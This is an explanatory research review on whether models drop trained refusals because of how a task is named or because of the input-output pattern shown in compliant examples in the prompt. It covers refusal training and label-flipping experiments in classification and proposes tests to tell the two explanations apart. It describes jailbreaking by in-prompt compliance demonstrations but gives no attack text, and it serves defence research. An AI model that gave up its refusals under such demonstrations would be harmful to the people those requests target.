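# Do task labels or demonstrated examples make language models override trained refusals?

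## Refusals, examples in the prompt, and the two explanations

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word (a token). After a model has learned to produce language, companies that offer it as an assistant train it to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with building a weapon. A trained refusal is a refusal that results from this later training. Trained refusals can fail when the prompt (the text that the model receives before it answers) contains examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. After such examples, some models stop refusing the next harmful request.

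A model may override a trained refusal because of the meaning of the words that name or frame the task, or because it picks up the pattern that links requests to answers in the examples, whatever the task is called. The difference matters in practice because a defence that screens the wording of task descriptions would miss a pattern that works under any description.

### How models learn to refuse

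Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released the data and intermediate versions as well as the finished models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by two shorter stages on selected data. The result is a base model, which continues text well but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

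Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The model trains on pairs of prompts and good responses, and the objective, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains, is still next-token prediction. To teach refusal, developers add harmful prompts whose target response is a refusal. For a prompt x and a target response made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training lowers the sum

−log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) − …

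where p is the probability that the model gives to each token. Nothing in this sum mentions harm. A refusal is simply the text that makes the sum small after a harmful prompt. Modest amounts of such data go a long way: *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusal pairs made up about 5% of the training mix and the model then responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

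Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), for instance, the model answers each harmful prompt several times. If it gives both a refusal and an unsafe answer, the refusal becomes the chosen answer and the unsafe one the rejected answer. Safety examples make up a small part of the fine-tuning data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces counts for Olmo 3 in which two safety datasets supply about 60,000 of 2.1 million supervised examples and about 14,000 of 150,000 preference pairs.

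Developers may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and a scoring rule rewards the better ones. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early assistant, using a reward model fitted to ranked outputs (*RISA*, 2026). Olmo 3's training uses rewards that a fixed rule can check. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5, in which the reward for an answer to a safety-related prompt is its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A clearly unsafe answer therefore gets no reward however helpful it is, while a refusal that offers useful alternatives can still score well.

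Post-training, which covers all training after the base model, has a large effect on refusals. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on 100 harmful prompts. The base model refused 21% of them, a version with only supervised fine-tuning refused 99%, and Meta's finished assistant refused 98%. Later stages do not always make a model safer. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 gave unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests. The rate fell from 39.0% in the base model to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning. It then rose with preference optimisation, and was 3.9% in the finished assistant, after reinforcement learning.

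### Examples in the prompt

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour that comes from examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each example is called a demonstration and consists of an input followed by an output. A prompt might contain eight film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a ninth review with the answer left blank. "Positive" and "negative" are output labels, the words used as answers in the demonstrations. A heading such as "Sentiment of film reviews" is a task label, which names the task being demonstrated. The input-output mapping is the rule that the demonstrations follow, here that favourable reviews receive one word and unfavourable reviews the other. The rule would be the same if the two words were "foo" and "bar".

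Framing is whatever the prompt presents a piece of text as, which is broader than a task label. For example, in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed models the same harmful answers either as behaviour to continue or as documents to consult. A model also has a semantic prior, which is the meaning it already associates with a word or task before it reads the demonstrations. Because of this prior, "positive" is a likely continuation after a glowing review even when the prompt contains no examples.

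Pretraining teaches a model to continue patterns. This makes in-context learning useful, but it can also interfere with post-training, which tries to make the model behave as one stable assistant in any context. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, tested this conflict in a harmless setting. They told a model to answer every question with, for example, "USA", then filled the conversation with up to 50 turns in which the assistant had answered "EU". In tests with a fixed answer, the 13 models' average rates of following the instruction ranged from 1% to 99%.

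A harmful request that follows a series of compliant answers creates a similar conflict between the model's training to refuse and the pattern of answering in the prompt. Researchers usually measure the outcome by the compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model does not refuse. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) uses this rate to compare different mixtures of demonstrations.

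### The label account and the mapping account

According to the label account, models override refusals because of what the labels and framing mean. Demonstrations matter mainly because they help establish what kind of task it is, which a description could also do. This account is false if changing the description while keeping the demonstrations fixed does not change the compliance rate.

According to the mapping account, the model overrides its trained refusal because the demonstrations show a input-output mapping, roughly "a harmful request receives a helpful answer", and the model extends it to the next request. This account is false if demonstrations that follow a different rule, under the same description, produce just as much compliance.

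The closest published parallel to these two explanations is the distinction between task recognition and task learning, which Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) draw for ordinary classification in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the inputs and the set of possible answers, then applies what it learned in pretraining. It does not use the pairing of inputs with answers, so shuffling the answers among the inputs would not change its prediction. In task learning, the model uses the pairs to learn a new mapping from inputs to answers.

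The distinction between recognising a task and learning a new mapping fits refusals imperfectly, because a model can recognise a task from its examples without a heading that names it. Pan and colleagues also concede that what looks like learning a new mapping may be a more advanced kind of recognition, in which the model matches the pattern to a concept from pretraining. The mapping account as stated here is compatible with either possibility, since it requires only that the demonstrated rule, rather than the words around it, causes the model to override its refusal.

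### A worked example with known answers

Suppose two imaginary models each classify the sentiment of reviews with 90% accuracy when the demonstrations carry ordinary labels, on a test with equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable reviews. One is a pure label-follower, which uses the meanings of the output labels and ignores how the demonstrations pair them with reviews. The other is a pure mapping-follower, which learns the pairing and ignores what the labels mean. Nobody can tell the two models apart with ordinary labels, because the meanings and the pairing agree.

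In a test with flipped labels, the experimenter swaps the output labels in every demonstration, so that favourable reviews carry "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive", but still scores the model against the true answers. The label-follower stays at 90%. The mapping-follower judges 90% of the reviews correctly but gives the swapped word for each, so those answers are wrong. It misjudges the remaining 10%, and swapping the word makes those answers correct, so it scores 10%. A very low score is therefore a sign that the model has learned from the examples. Wei and Zhou (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, report that one large model's score fell from 90% to 22.5%.

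Semantically unrelated labels, such as "foo" and "bar", give the opposite result. An answer now counts as right if it matches the pairing in the demonstrations. The labels' meanings don't indicate an answer, so the label-follower picks at random and scores 50%, while the mapping-follower still scores 90%.

| Output labels in the demonstrations | Pure label-follower | Pure mapping-follower |
|---|---|---|
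| Ordinary | 90% | 90% |
| Fully flipped | 90% | 10% |
| Semantically unrelated | 50% | 90% |
| Assigned at random | 90% | 50% |

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reported a result close to the label-follower's in the last row. Random labels barely reduced accuracy on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks, which made many researchers doubt that models use the mapping at all.

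Real models may fall in between. Suppose a model follows the mapping on a share w of the test items and the label meanings on the rest. Its expected score with flipped labels is 0.9(1 − w) + 0.1w, or 0.9 − 0.8w. With unrelated labels it is 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w, or 0.5 + 0.4w. A model that scores 50% with flipped labels would have w = 0.5, and should then score 70% with unrelated ones. If it scores only 50% there too, the mixture doesn't describe it, and the flipped labels may just have made the model guess, so interpreting either score requires the other.

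### The same tests applied to refusals

Most demonstrations of the problem correspond to the row with ordinary labels. The prompt describes a task that calls for compliance and the examples show it, so both explanations predict more compliance. To separate them, an experimenter has to change either the label or the examples while keeping the other fixed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model complies with 5% of harmful test requests when the prompt contains nothing else, and with 60% when the prompt also contains a task label that invites compliance and examples that show it.

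| Change to the prompt | Label account predicts | Mapping account predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the examples, give the task a neutral name | Fall to about 5% | Stay near 60% |
| Keep the name, use examples in which the assistant declines | Stay near 60% | Fall to 5% or below |
| Remove the examples, keep the name | Stay near 60% | Fall to about 5% |

Removing the examples is the weakest of these tests because it shortens the prompt as well as removing the mapping, and either change could cause a fall in compliance. Replacing the examples with others of similar length is a better test because it keeps the prompt length about the same. Renaming the task is also difficult, since a name that seems neutral to the experimenter may still affect whether the model complies.

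Both pure accounts could also be wrong. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to interpret one word as another, for 870 ordered pairs of words. The instruction alone raised the probability of the substitute word from 0% to 59% in sentences where the original word belonged. They then inserted a single sentence that used one of the two words. This sentence had almost no effect without the instruction, but after the instruction it could preserve, weaken or reverse the new meaning, depending on how its use of the word related to the instruction.

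Goworek and Dubossarsky's test involved no harmful requests, but if refusals behave the same way, the name alone might produce 5% compliance, the examples under a neutral name might also produce 5%, and the two together might produce 60%. An experiment therefore needs four conditions: the name alone, the examples alone, both, and neither.

### Three gaps between classification and refusal

Classification experiments mostly change output labels, whereas the question about refusals mostly concerns task labels and framing, so results for one may not hold for the other. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, varied the two separately in a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Some of their prompts described the task properly, and one replaced the description with a remark about boiling bonito flakes.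 Models learned about as fast with irrelevant wording as with proper instructions, but were much more sensitive to the choice of answer words. This shows that the two kinds of label can have very different effects in the same model. However, the models of that period were far weaker than current ones, so the finding doesn't indicate how much task labels matter today. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) uses a design closer to renaming the task, comparing the standard instruction for a familiar task with one that asks for a defined departure from it.

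A refusal is also free text rather than a class label. Pan and colleagues studied only classification tasks because these were easier to adapt to their random and abstract labels. Open-ended answers have no 50% baseline for guessing and no single opposite to swap in. The line between refusing and complying is also uncertain. Yuan and colleagues trained their model to choose among a direct answer, a restricted answer that stays general, and a refusal that points to alternatives, and the restricted answer doesn't fit a count that allows only refusal or compliance.

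The experiments measure refusal differently, so their compliance rates are not interchangeable. Du and colleagues counted a refusal when a phrase such as "I can't" appeared at the start of the output. Dai and Patel used a trained classifier, and Latif and colleagues asked another model whether the text gave substantive help with the harmful request. A vague answer that doesn't open with such a phrase would count as compliance under Du and colleagues' method but as safe under Latif and colleagues' method.

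The most basic difference between the two cases is where the prior comes from. In the sentiment example, the model resists flipped labels because it learned in pretraining what "positive" means. Its resistance to harmful requests comes mainly from later training. Pretraining contributes something, since the base version of Llama-3.1-8B refused about a fifth of the time, but there is also internal evidence that later training changes refusal. Du and colleagues found that a direction in the model's internal activity associated with refusal differed between the base and post-trained versions, while a similar direction for true and false statements stayed almost the same. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three training methods across three models and found that the method, not only the data, changed how the models computed refusal.

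A model that readily gives up the ordinary meaning of "positive" might therefore still hold to a refusal, or the other way round. Camassa and Shiller's harmless test offers some evidence that trained preferences make models less likely to follow a pattern that conflicts with them. When the instruction was to keep answering "I love being helpful" and the demonstrated turns contained "I hate being helpful", models followed the instruction in 32% of trials on average. When the two sentences were swapped, they followed it in 18%.

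## Classification experiments that change the labels across model sizes

Experiments on ordinary classification seem to contradict each other. Random labels in the demonstrations did little harm to one group of models, while flipped labels made another group give mostly wrong answers. Much of the conflict arises because the experimenters changed different things and scored the answers differently. Model size explains some of the rest, but probably less than the best-known study suggested.

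### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues tested six language models, ranging from 774 million parameters (weights) to the 175 billion of OpenAI's GPT-3. They counted these as 12 models because they ran each one in two ways. The direct method gives the model an input and compares the probabilities of the possible labels. The channel method gives the model each label in turn and compares how probable the input becomes. The tests covered 26 datasets, 16 for classification and ten for multiple choice, but the two largest models ran on only six of them.

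Min and colleagues compared correct labels with labels picked at random from the task's possible answers, normally using 16 demonstrations per prompt. Random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly every model, with an average drop of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. When they varied the number of demonstrations between 8 and 32 in two of the smaller models, the drop stayed below two points.

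Because correct pairing contributes so little, the researchers removed other features of the demonstrations one at a time to find out what was helping. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in three of the four combinations of model and method that they tried. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points under the direct method, but by at most 2 points under the channel method, in which the model doesn't have to produce the label. Giving only the inputs or only the labels was about as bad as giving no demonstrations.

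Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the model the set of possible answers, the kind of text to expect and the format of an input followed by a label. They wrote that language models "do not learn new tasks at test time" under a strict definition of learning, but allowed that adapting to the format and the available answers could count as learning in a looser sense.

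However, the test with random English words could not show whether a model can learn a consistent pairing of reviews with arbitrary words. The researchers assigned the words to the inputs at random, which removed the mapping from inputs to labels as well as the familiar labels.

### Evidence that correct labels matter

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that averages over many datasets hide large differences between them. On one hate-speech dataset, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, which Min and colleagues had also tested, scored about 80 points lower when every demonstration had a wrong label than when every label was right.

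To measure the effect more generally, Yoo and colleagues varied the share of correct labels across 17 classification datasets and fitted a straight line:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (percentage of demonstrations with correct labels)

They call the slope β₁ the sensitivity. Its average over the datasets was as high as 0.309, which means that accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for each percentage point of labels that became wrong. Random labels in a two-class task are about half correct, so replacing correct labels with random ones would lower accuracy by about 15 points. This is several times the loss measured by Min and colleagues, who replied that they had measured the effect of random labels directly, while their critics had estimated it by interpolation. The reply is partly persuasive, because a model might tolerate a few wrong labels and change its answers only when most are wrong, in which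 case a straight line would exaggerate the effect of random labels. But the straight line fitted the data fairly well.

The slopes for individual datasets ranged from slightly negative to 0.815. Where the slope was below 0.1, the models could hardly do the task even with correct labels. Wrong labels can do little to lower the accuracy of a model that is already guessing, so including such tasks in an average makes labels look unimportant. Min and colleagues acknowledged that several of their models, run by the direct method, were not significantly better than guessing on many classification datasets.

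The 80-point figure also needs some caution because the hate-speech dataset contains far more examples of one class than the other. Reversing the labels in a sample also reverses which label is more common, so a model that favours the common label would change most of its answers without learning any mapping. When Yoo and colleagues balanced the demonstrations in datasets of this kind, sensitivity fell, but GPT-J's average was still 0.308.

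Accuracy can also miss an effect, because it records only which label has the highest probability. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, therefore measured the average logarithm of the probability a model gives the correct label. On a standard set of film-review sentences, random labels lowered this average by 0.51 for Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, Llama-2-70B. If the logarithms are natural, that is like multiplying the correct label's probability by e^(−0.51), or about 0.60. A probability of 0.90 would fall to 0.54, but in a two-class task the correct label would still have the higher probability, so accuracy would not change.

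Llama-2-70B did worse with random labels on all nine tasks in the study. Kossen and colleagues suggest that Min and colleagues saw so little effect because they relied on accuracy, included tasks where performance was near the guessing level, tested only one model above 20 billion parameters, and mostly used 16 demonstrations. The last two matter because the harm from random labels grows with model size and the number of demonstrations.

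They also built a task that no model could have met in pretraining, using private messages between two of the authors. The model had to identify who wrote each message. Llama-2 models did better than guessing, and their accuracy rose as the prompt included more examples. This result is hard to explain unless the models learned something from the examples about how to match messages to their writers.

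Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning*, also found that correct labels matter significantly, especially in large models. But when they trained the same models on the same examples by adjusting the weights, wrong labels did more damage than they had in the prompt. So models use the pairing of inputs and labels in demonstrations, but less than an ordinary learning algorithm would.

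### Flipped and unrelated labels

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues reversed the labels instead of randomising them. They tested the GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex model families from OpenAI and the PaLM and Flan-PaLM families from Google. The seven tasks were film-review sentiment, financial sentiment, hate speech, duplicate questions, whether one sentence follows from another (textual entailment), whether a sentence is subjective, and what type of answer a question calls for. Each prompt held 16 demonstrations per class. A two-class task therefore had 32, twice as many as Min and colleagues normally used. Each model answered 100 test items per dataset.

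They left question types out of the flipping test because that task has six classes, so no label has a single opposite. In the other tasks, they flipped a growing share of the demonstration labels, from none to all, and always scored the model against the true answers. Every prompt contained equal numbers of each class, so flipping all the labels did not change how often each one appeared. This avoids the label-frequency problem in the hate-speech result.

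A model that is merely confused by the flipped labels scores about 50%, so a score far below 50% means that the mapping has overridden the semantic prior, as in the earlier worked example. Luck is an implausible explanation for a large gap, because the standard error of a guesser's average score over six datasets of 100 items each is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 600), or about two points.

The large model whose average accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5% under full flipping was text-davinci-002, from the InstructGPT family. In the mixture model introduced earlier, where a model follows the mapping on a share w of the items and the label meanings on the rest, the expected score is 0.903 − 0.806w. Setting this equal to 0.225 gives w ≈ 0.84, so text-davinci-002 behaved as if it followed the demonstrated rule on about five items in six. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%. (Flan-PaLM, the version with further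 training on instructions, never fell significantly below chance.)

The GPT-3 models dropped to about 50% but not below it, which Wei and colleagues interpret as removing the prior without overriding it. However, a score at chance is harder to interpret than that, because the largest GPT-3 model, davinci, was already guessing on duplicate questions and textual entailment when the labels were correct. Reversing its answers on those tasks would not have pushed its score below 50%.

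Semantically unrelated labels gave a similar pattern. Replacing the normal labels with "foo" and "bar" lowered small models' accuracy much more than large models', with davinci again an exception. On textual entailment, the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters stayed near chance, and only the 540-billion-parameter model did well. On hate speech, PaLM improved at a smaller scale, between 8 and 62 billion parameters. In the Codex family, the two weaker models were near chance on both tasks, while the strongest, code-davinci-002, exceeded 80% on both. On easier tasks such as film-review sentiment, even small models could beat chance with arbitrary labels.

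Comparing the two tests shows whether a model failed to learn a rule or failed to override the labels' usual meanings. On film reviews, the mid-sized model text-curie-001 followed the demonstrated rule up to 74 points more accurately when the labels were "foo" and "bar" than when they were the usual words in reverse. The model could therefore learn the rule, but it mostly failed to apply it when the labels already had the opposite meaning.

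Models also rely on the meaning of the inputs to follow the mapping. Wei and colleagues kept the unrelated labels but replaced growing shares of the input words with other words from the same prompt. When they replaced every word, even the strongest models performed at chance on almost all tasks. A model must still recognise a favourable review to label it "foo".

All of these models date from 2022 or earlier and are far weaker than current assistants. The results show that a mapping can override a prior and how to detect this, but the sizes at which it happened are weak evidence about today's models.

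### Noise and a consistent new rule

Random labels and flipped labels test different things. Suppose a prompt contains 16 reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative" at random. On average, eight labels match the review's sentiment and eight don't. The examples teach no useful rule, so a model can fall back on its prior and still answer correctly. If the experimenter instead flips every label, all 16 examples support one simple rule, which contradicts the prior.

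A model may therefore be able to learn mappings and still do well with random labels, because random labels give it no alternative mapping to follow. This removes most of the conflict between the two studies. Min and colleagues showed that noise in the labels does little harm to the models they tested, while Wei and colleagues found that consistently reversing the labels changes the answers of other models. The studies also overlap, because flipping half the labels in a two-class task is the same as randomising them, and there the models up to davinci behaved similarly in both.

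Min and colleagues ran one test closer to flipping, in which every demonstration had a wrong label. GPT-J and the 774-million-parameter MetaICL kept 92% to 100% of the benefit of demonstrations in three of the four combinations of model and task type, but GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification. The classification results are the better comparison with flipping, and they resemble those of the smaller models in the later study. In the multiple-choice tasks, the options change from one question to the next, so wrong answers don't form a consistent relabelling.

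Pan and colleagues tested both random and arbitrary labels on the same models, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Accuracy with random labels was above chance even in the smallest models and hardly changed with size. Accuracy with arbitrary labels started lower but rose steeply, and in the largest models with 32 demonstrations it was well above the accuracy with random labels. Small models could already recognise a familiar task, while the ability to learn a new pairing of inputs and labels grew with size. An experiment on small models with random labels would therefore mostly measure task recognition.

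But the two studies disagree about davinci. Pan and colleagues found that with 16 demonstrations it did as well with arbitrary labels as with correct ordinary ones. Wei and colleagues found that on many tasks its performance dropped more with unrelated labels than that of any other GPT-3 model. The studies used different datasets and prompts, and Pan and colleagues mainly used numbers as labels instead of "foo" and "bar". Whether a given model can learn an arbitrary mapping seems to depend on how it is tested.

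### The wording around the demonstrations

A few of the results concern the wording around the demonstrations, which is closer to the question about refusals than output labels are.

Yoo and colleagues varied how fully the prompt described the task. As well as sensitivity, they measured how much of the benefit of demonstrations depends on correct labels:

(accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with no demonstrations)

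If a model scores 80% with correct labels, 70% with random ones and 50% with no demonstrations, the ratio is 10/30, so a third of the benefit from demonstrations depends on correct labels. More detailed task descriptions lowered both the ratio and the sensitivity in GPT-J and in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, without reducing accuracy. The descriptions apparently gave these models some of the information they would otherwise have taken from the pairing of inputs with labels. The label account predicts this kind of effect, although here the description and the correct labels indicated the same task.

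In a variation on three datasets, Wei and colleagues kept the unrelated labels but replaced their usual neutral headings, "Input" and "Output", with ones that indicated the task, such as "Review" and "Sentiment". The smallest Codex model became less accurate on all three datasets, the middle one gave mixed results and the largest hardly changed. The researchers suggest that meaningful headings encourage a small model to rely on its prior instead of learning the arbitrary labels.

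This test comes close to changing a task label while holding the mapping fixed, and the strongest model followed the mapping. However, the test is small, and its headings described the task accurately. A heading that named a different task, or a task the model had learned to refuse, might have a larger effect.

### Does the ability emerge with scale?

Wei and colleagues call overriding semantic priors an emergent ability, meaning one that is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. Their data support a weaker claim, because OpenAI had not published the sizes of its InstructGPT and Codex models and the researchers assumed an order. They also could not tell whether InstructGPT differed from GPT-3 only in its later training, so the contrast between text-davinci-002 and davinci may have little to do with size. PaLM gives a cleaner comparison because its three versions had the same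 training data and procedure.

Wei and colleagues also counted davinci as small, despite its 175 billion parameters, because it behaved like the small models. If behaviour decides which models are small, the claim that small models cannot override priors becomes partly true by definition. One task was also a counterexample to that claim. When the researchers flipped the labels for subjective and objective sentences, accuracy fell in all the models, including the small ones. The researchers could not explain why this task was different.

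A 50% cut-off can also make a gradual change look sudden. In the mixture model, a model with ordinary accuracy a scores a − (2a − 1)w with flipped labels, where w is the share of items on which it follows the flipped mapping. This equals 50% when w = 0.5, whatever the value of a. With a = 0.9, a model that follows the mapping on 40% of items scores 58%, and one that follows it on 60% scores 42%. The first would count as unable to override its prior and the second as able to, although they differ only moderately in how often they follow the demonstrations.

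Later experiments tested for the ability in much smaller models. Štefánik, Kadlčík and Sojka (2024), in *Concept-aware Data Construction Improves In-context Learning of Language Models*, fine-tuned models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on two question-answering datasets. They selected training demonstrations that shared a pattern of reasoning with the question to be answered, preferring those that helped the model least, to encourage the model to learn the pattern from the demonstrations.

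They then tested the models on eight language tasks with unrelated and flipped labels. With unrelated labels, both models lost less accuracy than earlier models trained on dozens or more than a thousand tasks. Štefánik and colleagues conclude that robustness to label meanings does not require 100 billion parameters. The result was less clear with flipped labels, since the smaller model relied on the usual meanings about as much as the baselines did. Both models were also weak on some tasks with ordinary labels, so their scores had little room to fall when the labels changed. On textual entailment, the larger one scored 52 out of 100 with ordinary labels, on a measure of overlap with the correct answer.

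Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, tested seven models of roughly 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Three were transformers, which, like most language models, can look back at every earlier token. Two were state-space models, which carry forward a compressed summary of the text, and two were hybrids of these designs. The researchers consistently replaced each correct answer in the demonstrations with a particular wrong one and scored the models by the new rule. On average over 16 datasets, including hate speech and sentiment, all seven models scored higher with the demonstrations than without them.

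This shows that small models can learn something from flipped labels, but the standard is easier to meet than scoring below 50% against the true answers. Suppose a model with no demonstrations gives the ordinary answer 90% of the time in a two-class task, and so scores 10% by the flipped rule. If demonstrations raise that score to 35%, the model has gained 25 points but still gives the ordinary answer 65% of the time.

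| Study | Model size | Labels | Evidence of following the mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 8 to 540 billion for PaLM, unpublished for many others | Flipped | Accuracy below 50% against the true answers |
| Štefánik and colleagues | 1 and 3 billion | Unrelated and flipped | Smaller loss of accuracy than in comparison models |
| Wang and colleagues | About 1 to 1.5 billion | Flipped | Higher accuracy by the new rule than with no demonstrations |

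Demonstrations can also change a small model's answers when they show almost no mapping from inputs to labels. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six base models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight demonstrations that all had the same label, such as "cat". Accuracy on test items whose correct answer was "dog" was 12% or lower, compared with 51% to 86% when the demonstrations used both labels equally. When the labels were a mix of five nonsense words, four models assigned 42% to 67% of their probability to those words and less than 0.2% to "dog". Liu concludes that the models treat the labels in the demonstrations as a complete list of permitted answers.

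The accuracy of 12% does not imply that the models learned a reversed rule, because the test items all came from one class. A model that always answers "cat" would score 0% on them, but 50% on a test with equal numbers of cats and dogs. The result matters for refusals because prompts that demonstrate compliance also often show the same kind of response to every request. Unless some demonstrations show a different response, an experimenter cannot easily tell whether the model has learned how requests map to answers or is repeating the only kind of answer in the prompt.

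Large models do not always override their priors either. Kossen and colleagues found that when the demonstrated labels opposed a model's pretraining, performance typically stopped improving before the model had fully adopted the new rule. Larger models' apparent ability to override their priors may also be partly a weakness. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, a theoretical study from 2024, concludes that larger models take in more features of a prompt, including irrelevant ones, so wrong labels affect them more.

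The evidence suggests that models gradually become more likely to follow mappings that conflict with their priors as they get larger. It does not establish a size below which this is impossible, even though *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that models of 1 to 12 billion parameters could not reverse their labels. Training can also move models of the same size in opposite directions. Štefánik and colleagues made small models rely less on label meanings by choosing different training demonstrations. Min and colleagues tested MetaICL, an ordinary 774-million-parameter model that had received extra training on many tasks with demonstrations. It lost less than one point when the labels in its demonstrations were randomized, and they suspect that the extra training had taught it to ignore the mapping.

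## How training, reasoning and more examples shift the balance

Because refusals come mainly from later training, results for base models may not hold for assistants. Classification studies comparing models before and after further training suggest that this training can make a model better at learning a new mapping from inputs to labels, but less likely to follow it when the labels already have a meaning. More examples or written reasoning can also shift the balance without changing the weights.

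### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning means fine-tuning a model on a large collection of tasks phrased as instructions. Some of the training prompts also contain demonstrations. Flan-PaLM is PaLM after instruction tuning, so Wei and Zhou's tests of the two families compare models of the same size with and without it.

Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM when the labels were "foo" and "bar". The gain was largest in the smallest model. Flan-PaLM-8B scored 9.6 points higher than PaLM-8B and nearly matched PaLM-62B. But with flipped labels, Flan-PaLM followed the demonstrations less than PaLM did. Its accuracy never fell below random guessing, while PaLM's fell as low as 31%.

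The mixture model from the earlier worked example cannot explain why Flan-PaLM scored higher with both unrelated and flipped labels. It predicts that a model that follows the mapping more often will score higher with unrelated labels but lower with flipped ones. Explaining the result requires two quantities, one for the influence of the demonstrations and one for the influence of the labels' meanings.

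Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, measured the two separately in three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Each prompt had twelve demonstrations of a simple distinction, such as sentences about animals and sentences about food. The researchers then exchanged the two label words and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the label that the demonstrations support minus the log-probability of the other label. If R is the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations and P is the part that follows the meanings of the words, then

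margin with ordinary labels = R + P

margin with exchanged labels = R − P

Half the sum of the two margins is therefore R, and half the difference is P. In Llama-3.2-3B, the ordinary margin was 4.9 and R was 2.7, so P was about 2.2 and the exchanged margin about 0.5. At a margin of 0.5, the model gave the demonstrated label about 1.6 (e^0.5) times the probability of the other label. R and P were also about equal in the other two models, so those models were close to guessing when the labels were flipped.

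Instruction tuning could increase both R and P. If, to use invented numbers, it raised R from 2 to 3 and P from 1 to 4, the margin with unrelated labels, where P is zero, would rise from 2 to 3. With flipped labels, the margin would fall from 1 to −1, and the model would return to the ordinary answer. This matches Wei and Zhou's conclusion that instruction tuning strengthens both how well models learn mappings and how much they use priors, but has a larger effect on priors. The sum is a simplification, because Gao and Gao's margins with arbitrary labels were only about a third of those with ordinary labels, which is less than R. Meaningful words apparently also help a model use the demonstrations.

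Flan-PaLM's training used labels with their ordinary meanings, which may be why it strengthened the model's reliance on those meanings. Other kinds of later training may not have this effect. Text-davinci-002, whose accuracy fell furthest when labels were flipped, had also received later training, but the separate effect of that training is unknown.

Newer models show a similar but uneven pattern. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) compares how often base and instruction-tuned models go along with a contradictory belief stated in the prompt. The base versions generally did so at least as often as the tuned versions. Qwen3-8B was an exception, as its tuned version agreed with the stated belief 18.1% more on average.

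The format of the prompt matters too. When Liu gave two instruction-tuned models demonstrations that all had the same label, the models still copied that label if the prompt was plain text, and their accuracy was 52 to 87 points lower than with balanced demonstrations. In the chat format, the gap shrank to 18 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and reversed for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A plain-text test may therefore misjudge how strongly examples affect an assistant in a conversation.

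### Training on arbitrary labels

Symbol tuning is further fine-tuning on demonstrations whose usual labels have been replaced with arbitrary ones. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Flan-PaLM on prompts built from 22 classification datasets. They removed the task instructions and replaced the labels with symbols drawn from about 30,000 numbers, words and character strings. Each prompt had between 2 and 10 demonstrations per class. Without instructions or meaningful labels, the model had to infer the task from how inputs were paired with symbols.

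The researchers tested the models on 11 datasets that neither stage of fine-tuning had used, with new symbols and four demonstrations per class. They varied the task instructions and the output labels separately, so their effects can be compared. The table gives the largest model's average accuracy in per cent. Guessing would score 42.4%.

| What the prompt contains | Flan-PaLM-540B | After symbol tuning |
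|---|---|---|
| Instructions and ordinary labels | 82.2 | 84.4 |
| Ordinary labels, no instructions | 77.4 | 78.8 |
| Instructions, arbitrary labels | 70.7 | 80.0 |
| Arbitrary labels, no instructions | 58.1 | 63.6 |

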